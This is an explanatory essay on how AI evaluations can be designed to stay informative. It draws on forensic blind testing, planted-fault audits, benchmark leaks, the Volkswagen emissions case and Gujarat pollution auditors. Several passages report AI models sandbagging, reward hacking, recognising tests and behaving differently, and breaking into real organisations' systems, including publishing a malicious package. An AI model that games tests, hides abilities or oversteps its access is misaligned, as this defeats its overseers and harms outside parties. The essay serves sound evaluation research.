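Finding 18 of 20 planted faults gives a sensitivity of 90%, but because the sample is small, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Suppose the pharmacists also pass 90% of the sound copies, and the chain starts out 50% sure that a new assistant has a fault. A clean report should lower that probability to 10%. The probability should fall only to 26% if the true sensitivity is 68%, and to about 1% if it is 99%. A summary of the results should include this range.

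Testing with more faults narrows the interval. Finding 180 of 200 would put sensitivity between about 85% and 94%. To show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 90% of such faults, the pharmacists would need a test of at least 29 faults, and with only 29 they would have to find them all. The faults must also differ from one another, for the same reason that prompts must. If twenty copies all double the dose of paracetamol, the result mostly shows whether the pharmacists check paracetamol.

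### What an attack success rate leaves out

People who try to break AI systems often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which they got a system to do something harmful. Kaur asks how often the same procedure would succeed against a safe system, to show why a high rate doesn't prove that the test was thorough.

A tester might get an assistant to describe an overdose in a short story, and a strict scorer might count the story as harmful. If nearly every assistant will write the story, the attack reveals almost nothing about which assistants are dangerous.

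Let *q*₁ be the chance that one complete attempt succeeds against an unsafe system and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. These are the procedure's sensitivity and one minus its specificity. The evidence from one clean result, in bits, is

log₂ [(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)].

The table starts from a 50% belief that the system is unsafe, and each bit halves the odds that it is. The first, third and fourth procedures use Kaur's illustrative rates. The second shows that a procedure with a lower success rate can be better.

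| Success on unsafe systems | Success on safe systems | Evidence from one clean result | Belief that the system is unsafe after a clean result | Belief after a successful attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.99 bits | 34% | 98% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% | 51% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |

Three of these procedures could be advertised as having the same 90% success rate, but one is very informative, one is weak and one is useless. Five clean results in a row from the 90%/85% procedure provide 2.92 bits, less than the 3.17 bits from a single clean result of the 90%/10% procedure. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide 3.17 bits about whether a failure rate is 0.1% or half that.

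To measure *q*₁, evaluators need what Kaur calls a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their procedure succeeds on them. Measuring *q*₀ is harder because someone has to establish that a system is acceptable. If evaluators can only say that *q*₀ is at most 30%, they can use 30% in the formula, but this will understate the strength of the evidence from a clean result.

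### Blind tests in forensic laboratories

Forensic laboratories have tested analysts on samples with known answers for decades, and the analysts usually know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 national study that sent laboratories some declared test samples and some disguised as ordinary evidence. The laboratories made more errors on the disguised samples, both false positives and false negatives.

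Their own laboratory, the Houston Forensic Science Center, began adding disguised test cases, known as blind cases, to its workload in 2015. Its quality division, which is separate from the sections that analyse evidence, invents suspects and addresses, enters the cases in the police computer system and submits them with real evidence. The laboratory aims for blind cases to make up about 5% of completed casework. By the end of 2018, it had submitted 973 blind cases and completed 901, all of them satisfactorily.

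Analysts recognised 51 test cases as tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality division began writing more messily or with the wrong hand. One examiner correctly suspected a test because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun. Analysts who spot a test get a Starbucks gift card, and those who guess wrongly pay a dollar. Analysts have to give their reasons, which lets the division fix whatever gave the test away.

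The perfect score is stronger evidence for some sections than for others. The toxicology section completed 368 blind cases without recognising them as tests, so by the rule of three its rate of unsatisfactory results on such cases is probably below 0.8%. The audio and video section completed only four, so the upper limit on its rate is 53%. A single figure for the whole laboratory would hide this difference.

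Cases graded "satisfactory" could also contain mistakes. In one drug case, the supervisor and the analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint check, and the analysis then made the check impossible. The laboratory added a third person to look for the box. In another case, the quality division had contaminated a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, and the analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in it. People who plant faults in AI models can likewise introduce faults they didn't intend, and without the check in step 2 they would mark a competent evaluator wrong for reporting them.

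Scoring rules matter even more in firearms work, where examiners judge whether two bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) analysed 51 of Houston's blind cases. Examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match, but they called 225 of 558 comparisons inconclusive, an answer the laboratory accepts when the marks are poor. They correctly ruled out 37 of the 143 pairs from different guns and called the other 106 inconclusive. Their score on these pairs is therefore 100% if inconclusive answers are acceptable and 26% if they are not.

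Either figure can be reported honestly. The first matters most to a defendant who fears a false match, and the second to one who hopes the evidence will clear him. The same difficulty arises when an AI evaluator reports "we could not rule out a problem". A procedure should require evaluators to publish how many such verdicts they gave on faulty systems and how many on sound ones, so that readers can count them in the way that suits their decision.

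Easy tests can also create false confidence in the people who pass them. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines a widely used commercial test for firearms examiners, on which error rates are usually 1% or less. Lawyers cite these rates in court. The president of the company that sells the test has acknowledged commercial pressure to make it easier.

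In 2023 the company issued a harder test. Examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun, and none of the four had come from it. One came from an obviously different type of gun, but on the other three, examiners declared a false match 19% of the time. Nearly half of the answers were inconclusive, and 37% of the rest were wrong. The examiners' professional association found that some had guessed or let expectations influence them. Scurich and Albright put more of the blame on how the field designs and runs its tests. The 19% comes from one unusual test and is no better as a general error rate than the 1%. But the same profession produced both figures, so a sensitivity or specificity means little unless the report describes how hard the cases were.

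Houston's 5% would be too low for most AI evaluators. At that rate, an institute that tests 40 systems a year would receive two planted ones a year and need more than 14 years to collect 29. Several evaluators could share a set of planted models, or an evaluator could run a concentrated exercise, as AI researchers have mostly done. Concentrated exercises are only partly blind, because the evaluators know they are being tested, and they will probably try harder than usual as a result.

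### Exercises with AI models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the trainers did not intend. Four teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This showed that the search could succeed. It is a very rough measure of sensitivity, because three out of four is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all four teams were looking for the same fault.

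AuditBench has more variety. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted each one in two ways, by training on conversations that showed the behaviour or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which made 56 models in all. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as success.

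The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations using ordinary chat alone, and in 58% using the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue. How the behaviour was planted mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time for the easiest combination of training methods and 22% for the hardest.

Averages also hid what each tool was good at. When the agent could read results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, its overall success fell to 30.9%. But it recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 with chat alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the count fell from 60 to 37. A buyer worried about one fault should ask for the sensitivity to that fault, and an evaluator could reasonably run the agent both with Petri and with chat alone.

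On the hardest group of models, the auditor was less successful with 9 of the 12 tools than with chat alone. One tool alters a model's internal processing to make it more honest. Models treated this way often reported faults they did not have, so the auditor followed false leads.

The main gap in AuditBench is that every model in it has a planted fault. An agent that must make ten guesses will also make ten about a sound model, so the success rates don't measure specificity.

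Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, filled that gap on a much smaller scale. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team, at the UK's AI Security Institute and two other organisations, prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three could have harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to tempt the auditors into false alarms. Each sandbagging model had a password that restored its full performance, which let the team prove that training had not removed the ability.

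The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three sound models. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, they were allowed to train the models, which helped them identify the sandbagger they had missed. Their score rose to two out of five, the same as if they had flagged every model without examining any.

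This does not show how often such auditors are wrong in general. Three false alarms on three sound models are consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 29% to 100%, and the team had built these models to be confusing. But without the sound models, the exercise would have made the auditors' work look much better.

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) shows how easily an auditor's results can change. In Petri, one AI model invents a scenario and acts out the user and the tools, the target model responds, and other models score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. Earlier researchers had given the auditing model a real codebase to make its scenarios more realistic, and the study tested what else this does. When Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself, the average score for reward hacking fell from 4.8 without a codebase to 1.3 with one. When Grok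 4.5 audited DeepSeek V4 Flash, the score fell from 3.9 to 1.8. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, scores were already so low that a fall would hardly have shown.

Context made up of records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark and the benchmark's abstract had the opposite effect, raising the reward-hacking score in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The abstract alone produced most of the increase. Neither kind of context consistently affected the other two behaviours in the study.

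Slater and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall. The codebase may have made the auditor less inventive, or the target may cheat less when a task looks real. The new audit is worse if the first explanation is right, but may be more accurate if the second is. The study can't distinguish them because it used ordinary models, and nobody knew how often those models really cheat. Researchers could repeat it on models with planted reward hacking, after measuring how often each one cheats in real coding work, and see which version of the auditor comes closer to the measured rate. Until someone does, an evaluator who changes an auditor's instructions, tools or background material should assume that the auditor's old sensitivity figure no longer applies.

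### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

The main objection to all these exercises is that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed by itself. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, and this may leave traces that ordinary training would not.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads text, before and after fine-tuning. In models from four families of experiments, the differences revealed the subject of the training, even on the first few words of unrelated web pages. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the differences pointed to words like "culinary". An AI agent that could see this information was over 30 times better at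 identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the model. An auditing tool that relies on such traces could score very well on faults planted by fine-tuning and fail on natural ones.

Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of planting the same behaviour. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour, by analogy with laboratory animals.) They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An auditor's success therefore could not depend simply on how obvious the quirk was.

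Detection still varied greatly with the planting method. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the data for one of the model's normal training stages, often produced the models hardest to audit. Training a second model on the first one's answers usually made the quirk much harder to find. These results support the objection, at least for tools that examine a model's internals. No planting method consistently made detection easiest across quirks, tools and models, so evaluators cannot correct for the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from their measured sensitivity.

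Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that crude training may damage a model in other ways. One published set of models was trained to answer only yes or no, and when one of them was asked to explain a decision, it gave no reason, which deprived auditors of an obvious clue. The paper proposes checking that a model with a planted fault shows it only when it should, keeps its general abilities, and otherwise writes and computes much like the original model.

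They applied these checks to models with planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. Models with the racial bias tended to reveal more about it when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while models with a gender bias tended to reveal less when they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that realism doesn't always make a fault harder to find.

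The advice on planting faults is not settled either. Wang and colleagues recommend against mixing in general conversations, because it made the models' written reasoning less natural in every comparison they ran. Their models had almost none of the traces that Minder and colleagues wanted to remove, so mixing could do little good. They got better results by averaging the altered model with the original, which kept most of the planted bias and undid much of the damage.

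For now, it is sensible to plant each fault in several ways and report the sensitivity for each. If a procedure finds 90% of faults planted one way and 30% of the same faults planted another way, averaging the results to 60% would hide a weakness that may or may not extend to natural faults. A poor result on planted faults is also more informative than a good one. Auditors who miss a fault planted fairly crudely have little reason to expect to find subtler ones, but finding it may only mean that the test was too easy, especially if the real model can detect that it is being tested and the model with the planted fault cannot.

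Evaluators can supplement planted faults with natural ones that have already been discovered. A developer could keep old versions of a model whose faults emerged only after release, and include them in a later round of testing under new names. These faults are realistic, and the original procedure missed them, but they are a biased sample because they include only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

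### Estimating how many natural faults remain

Another method needs no planting. Suppose that two teams of pharmacists examine the same assistant separately. The first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of all faults. If its 15 are half, there are about 30. In general,

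total faults ≈ (found by first team × found by second team) / found by both.

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about 5 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the teams had found 8 faults in common, it would be about 38 in total, with 10 or 11 unfound, and if they had found 12 in common, it would be 25, with 2 unfound. The estimate is also valid only if the assistant does not change between the two examinations, every reported fault is real, and somebody can tell when two reports describe the same fault. Most importantly, the second team must be no more likely to find a fault that the first team found than any other fault.

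That last assumption is usually false, because some faults are easier to find than others and people with similar training look in similar places. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the assistant has another 30 faults that appear only in Spanish, and neither team speaks Spanish. The teams' lists would not change, and the formula would still give 5 unfound faults when there were 35. If the teams instead divide the work between them, they will find few of the same faults and the estimate will be too high.

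Planted faults can show how wrong the independence assumption is. The chain could plant 20 faults in the assistant before either team sees it. If each team finds 10 of them and the teams' findings are independent, about 5 faults should be on both lists. If 9 are on both, the teams have found only 11 different planted faults, and the formula gives a total of about 11 instead of 20.

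## Keeping a test informative once developers and models know it

A procedure that finds nine of ten planted faults this year may find fewer next year, because developers and models will have had time to adapt to it. This is probably the most serious objection to codifying tests. Evaluators who publish a fixed test show everyone what to prepare for, and scores can then rise without any change in the property they are meant to measure.

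Volkswagen's diesel cars are a clear example of a developer exploiting a known test. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognised these conditions, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emission controls only then. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 35 times the limit on the road. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

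The laboratory test was precise and repeatable, but repeating it would only have produced the same misleading result. Still, the published limit gave the researchers a benchmark for their road measurements, so codification helped expose the fraud as well as making it possible. AI tests can lose their value in similar ways, often without anyone intending to deceive.

### Test questions in the training data

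Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which often includes published test questions and their answers. A model can then score well by remembering them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models without the final training that turns them into assistants) for this by giving them a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write the next questions in the same test, in order and with the correct answers, and in one case reproduced a typing error from the original.

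The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer. By that standard, 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had leaked into ERNIE, and so had 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9% and 0%. When the researchers marked every leaked answer wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

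The reversal is less conclusive than it looks, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. The published percentages imply that ERNIE correctly answered 71 of the 73 OpenBookQA questions it did not reproduce, or 97%, against 99% of those it did. Either ERNIE would have scored nearly as well without the leak, or those 73 questions had leaked too and the probe missed them. Testing ERNIE on new questions of the same kind could show which is true. Until then, the adjusted score is best read as a lower bound on ERNIE's ability.

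*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that gives an idea of how much leaks can raise scores. A small model trained on a mixture that included three copies of six whole benchmarks averaged 53.3% on them, compared with 42.5% for the same model after a similar amount of clean training. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%, but the contaminated model beat it on one mathematics test, by 44% to 38%, so a buyer who saw only that test would have chosen the weaker model.

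### Tuning to the measure

A developer can also raise a score without seeing the test questions, by training the assistant on similar ones or learning what the grader rewards. Whether this is a problem depends on how much the test covers. If the pharmacy chain's test covered everything customers ask about doses, training an assistant to pass it would produce a good assistant. But if the test always names one drug and asks for one number, the assistant may learn to answer only that kind of question.

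Slightly changing familiar tasks can help show whether a model has been tuned to them. MaxxBench alters the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Tuning could explain these drops, but the altered tasks may also be harder. Testing a model that predates the original tasks would help, since any drop in its score could not come from tuning to them.

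From outside, it can be hard to tell tuning from a leak. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its hidden grading tests check that each voice stays within a certain range. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges as part of its instructions, although they weren't there. That example is weak evidence on its own, because vocal ranges are standard in harmony textbooks. But an automatic judge found possible hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Schaeffer and Räuker, whose study the researchers were replicating, had also edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 still followed the rule, which is much harder to explain as a guess.

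### Models that recognise a test

Language models appear to learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do so. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) traced how this ability developed. One stage of training for OpenAI's o3 model was meant to improve general ability and included no alignment tests. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%.

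Later models have higher rates. The table adds figures from OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra and from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

| Model | Test | Share showing awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3, early and late in one training stage | Alignment tests | 2%, then 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's tests of deception and sabotage | 27.7% |
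| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replays of real coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replays of real coding tasks | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's automated audits | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audits | 43% |

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's November 2026 system card reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

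The rates depend heavily on the test and on how evaluators detect awareness. The rates for the OpenAI models count only recognition that the model wrote in its reasoning, so they miss any it left out. This is a growing problem, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has much more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. Anthropic's figures come from tools that examine the model's internal processing, and they count only cases in which a judge linked the awareness to a specific choice. As cheema objects, the card gives little or no information about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

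### How far awareness changes behaviour

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models, mostly small ones, the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18% of the plain requests, 13% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the response, and 12% when it said that the situation was real. The drop to 13% is what one would expect if models behave better when they know about a test, but that would not explain the slightly larger drop when they were told the situation was real.

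The averages also hide large differences. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points, but only 21 of the study's 140 comparisons between an introduction and the plain request were statistically significant. A simple keyword search for refusals would have found just one significant difference, so an evaluator who relied on it could have concluded that framing hardly matters. The study also told models what kind of situation they were in, which may affect them differently from working it out for themselves.

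The evidence for leading models is patchier. OpenAI says that o3's awareness of being tested causally influenced how often it misbehaved, but this awareness did not always make the model look better. In one test, the model learned that a high score would block its release. Between the end of an earlier training stage and release, the share of runs in which o3 reasoned about grading or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share in which it misbehaved rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, about falsifying logs, both shares fell steeply, to 2.7% and 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had become more honest or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

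Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for only three days, and the model showed high awareness of being tested. Apollo therefore did not consider low rates of misbehaviour to be substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

A simple calculation shows how much a clean result can lose. Suppose the pharmacy assistant never gives a dangerous dose when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share *a* of the test conversations. If the other conversations are typical of real use, then

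failure rate in real use = failure rate in the test / (1 − *a*).

If *a* is 50.6%, the true failure rate is about twice the measured one. Only 148 of the pharmacists' 299 clean conversations then provide evidence, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 2%. If the assistant recognises 90% of the conversations as tests without saying so, about 30 count and the limit is nearly 10%. Evaluators rarely know *a*, and the model's written reasoning usually gives only a minimum for it, so they should report the limit for several values of *a*. These limits may still be too low if the model is best at recognising the conversations in which it would otherwise have failed.

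### When the test is real

A model can also do harm because it treats a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, in records that its first search had missed.

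In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first assumed the model believed this, and later regretted that assumption. For its September assessment, Anthropic reran parts of the record with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unambiguous.

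Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Its behaviour depended far more on permission than on whether the situation was real. In Anthropic's reruns, it acted against the company 69% of the time, and 67% when it also saw a record showing that the business was years old. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero.

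Anthropic then simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do this on real systems. It may not, though, if they are as likely as Mythos 5 to call a real system a simulation.

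The exercises assumed that the models were cut off from the internet, which was false. A written procedure should list such assumptions and require a check of each one. For this assumption, a program inside the test environment could try to reach an outside address before and during every run, and stop the run if it succeeded. This would take almost no effort. It would not have prevented a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When a test allows internet access, the procedure has to state which systems the model may access, and someone has to monitor what it does.

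### Hidden and changing questions

The most direct defence against leaks is to keep the questions secret. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) does this by acting as a neutral host. Under NIST's July road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and developers submit models. NIST tests the models in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. According to NIST's schedule, testing began in August with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks, but it tests models in order of arrival and only as capacity allows, and the programme launched with results from a single model.

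Secrecy also makes a test's validity harder to check. Outsiders found the flaws in τ-bench because they could examine it, but nobody outside the host can examine hidden questions. A second organisation, bound to confidentiality, should therefore check the questions and the answer key.

Developers can also learn from the scores alone. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a hidden test of 200 questions, and every version would answer 80% of all such questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 85% by luck. Versions of one model tend to make the same errors, so luck would raise the best score by less in practice. A procedure should still limit submissions and require the number from each developer to be published.

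Even hidden questions become less secret with use, so it helps to replace them regularly. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how LiveBench adds new problems every month. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a hacking test from software vulnerabilities from the previous three months, because the model might have seen older ones in training. Evaluators can also generate questions automatically. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), three leading models were much worse at guessing missing parts of newly generated questions than of existing benchmark questions, which suggests they had not memorised the new ones.

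Replacing the questions makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 80% on 200 questions and its successor answers a different 200, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so an apparent gain of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving both models the new set, though this requires running the old model again.

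Old questions remain useful for detecting leaks. If a model scores 90% on last year's 200 questions and 80% on this year's, the gap is probably not chance, but the new questions may be harder. A model trained before either set existed can serve as a control. If that model does equally well on both sets, a leak of the old questions, or tuning to them, becomes the more likely explanation. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes a similar check that compares models whose training data end at different dates.

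### Surprise tests and real use

A model can recognise a test even if the questions are secret, since an artificial scenario can look artificial even if it is new. After the Volkswagen scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers it would add tests without saying what they would be, and the European Union added tests on real roads. Evaluators of AI can similarly add unannounced tests and test models under real conditions.

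An evaluator could run a surprise test by using the pharmacy assistant through an ordinary customer account. The developer could not prepare a special version, and the evaluator would test the product that customers get, including its filters. But developers may block accounts that send suspicious requests, so some tests would need an advance agreement that allows them without setting the date. An ordinary account also gives no access to the model's reasoning, which makes the model's awareness of being tested harder to measure.

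Tests drawn from real use more directly address the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model continue it while another AI simulated the tools. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. In tasks where neither model had written about being tested, the reduction was about 57%. The test awareness that GPT-6 Astra expressed in writing therefore does not explain its better result, though unexpressed awareness still could.

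These replays were fairly realistic. When a judge model was shown an original and a replay and asked which was the original, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The main limitation is that the method requires access to private conversations, which developers have and most outside evaluators do not. Past tasks also cannot include the new uses people will find for a more capable model.

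The last check compares behaviour in the test with behaviour in ordinary use, which is how Volkswagen was caught. Suppose the pharmacists found 3 dangerous recommendations in 3,000 test conversations, and later find 12 in 3,000 randomly chosen customer conversations. If the true rates were equal, at least 12 of the 15 dangerous recommendations would come from customer conversations less than 2% of the time. The chain should then suspect the test, although customers may also be asking harder questions than those in the test. This comparison comes too late for the customers who received those 12 recommendations, and it is useless for harms too rare or too severe to wait for. Where the comparison is possible, the procedure should state in advance how large a gap would lead the chain to withdraw the assistant.

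### What to publish and what to hide

An AI evaluator can codify and publish its method while keeping the questions secret, just as a school can publish a syllabus and marking rules without publishing the exam.

| Publish before the test | Keep hidden until the questions are retired |
| --- | --- |
| The claim, the conditions and the pass mark | The questions and the answer key |
| How evaluators choose and score questions | Which questions they chose |
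| How many attempts a developer gets | The dates of surprise tests |
| How evaluators check the test's setting | Which cases contain seeded faults |

Evaluators can publish a cryptographic hash of the full question set before they see any results. The hash is a short code computed from the set, and even a tiny change to the questions would produce a different one. When evaluators retire the set, they can release it. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the questions did not change, and look for errors in the answer key.

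The published method must also avoid giving every test the same recognisable feature. Volkswagen's software could detect emissions tests without secret information because the public procedure put every car on rollers. If every safety test tells an AI agent that it works for a fictional company and then leaves a password in plain view, a model can learn the pattern even if the company's name changes each time. Before using a new set of tests, evaluators could mix its conversations with real ones and ask several models to pick out the tests. If the models do much better than chance, the evaluators should revise the set.

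Hidden questions also need an expiry date. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that how much a score reveals depends partly on the benchmark's age and exposure. A procedure could therefore retire questions after a fixed number of uses, or sooner if a model reproduces one of them. Evaluators then have to pay for new questions, and if the procedure doesn't budget for this, they will probably reuse the old ones.

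## Choosing who evaluates, what they can see and who pays them

Developers usually choose and pay the evaluators of their AI systems. The best evidence of how such an arrangement affects results comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Economists changed who chose and paid the factories' pollution auditors, then compared the auditors' readings with independent ones.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

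Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times to measure pollution. Regulations codified the report's format and the audit team's qualifications, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the required samples.

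*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state regulator on 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The researchers made four changes for the rest.

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
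3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The percentages below follow from the study's regression estimates.

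| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit when the colleges repeated them | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Pollution varies from day to day, so two readings taken honestly can differ, but those differences would go in both directions. At least 34% of the favourable readings were false passes under the old system, compared with at least 8% under the new one.

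Auditors under the old system seem to have picked figures that would pass without attracting attention. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings did. The regulator could have noticed this clustering without visiting a plant, much as comparing reports exposed the repeated wording in the Delve leak.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so the scheme did not succeed just by attracting more honest firms.

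Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. The average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, so capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves it. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

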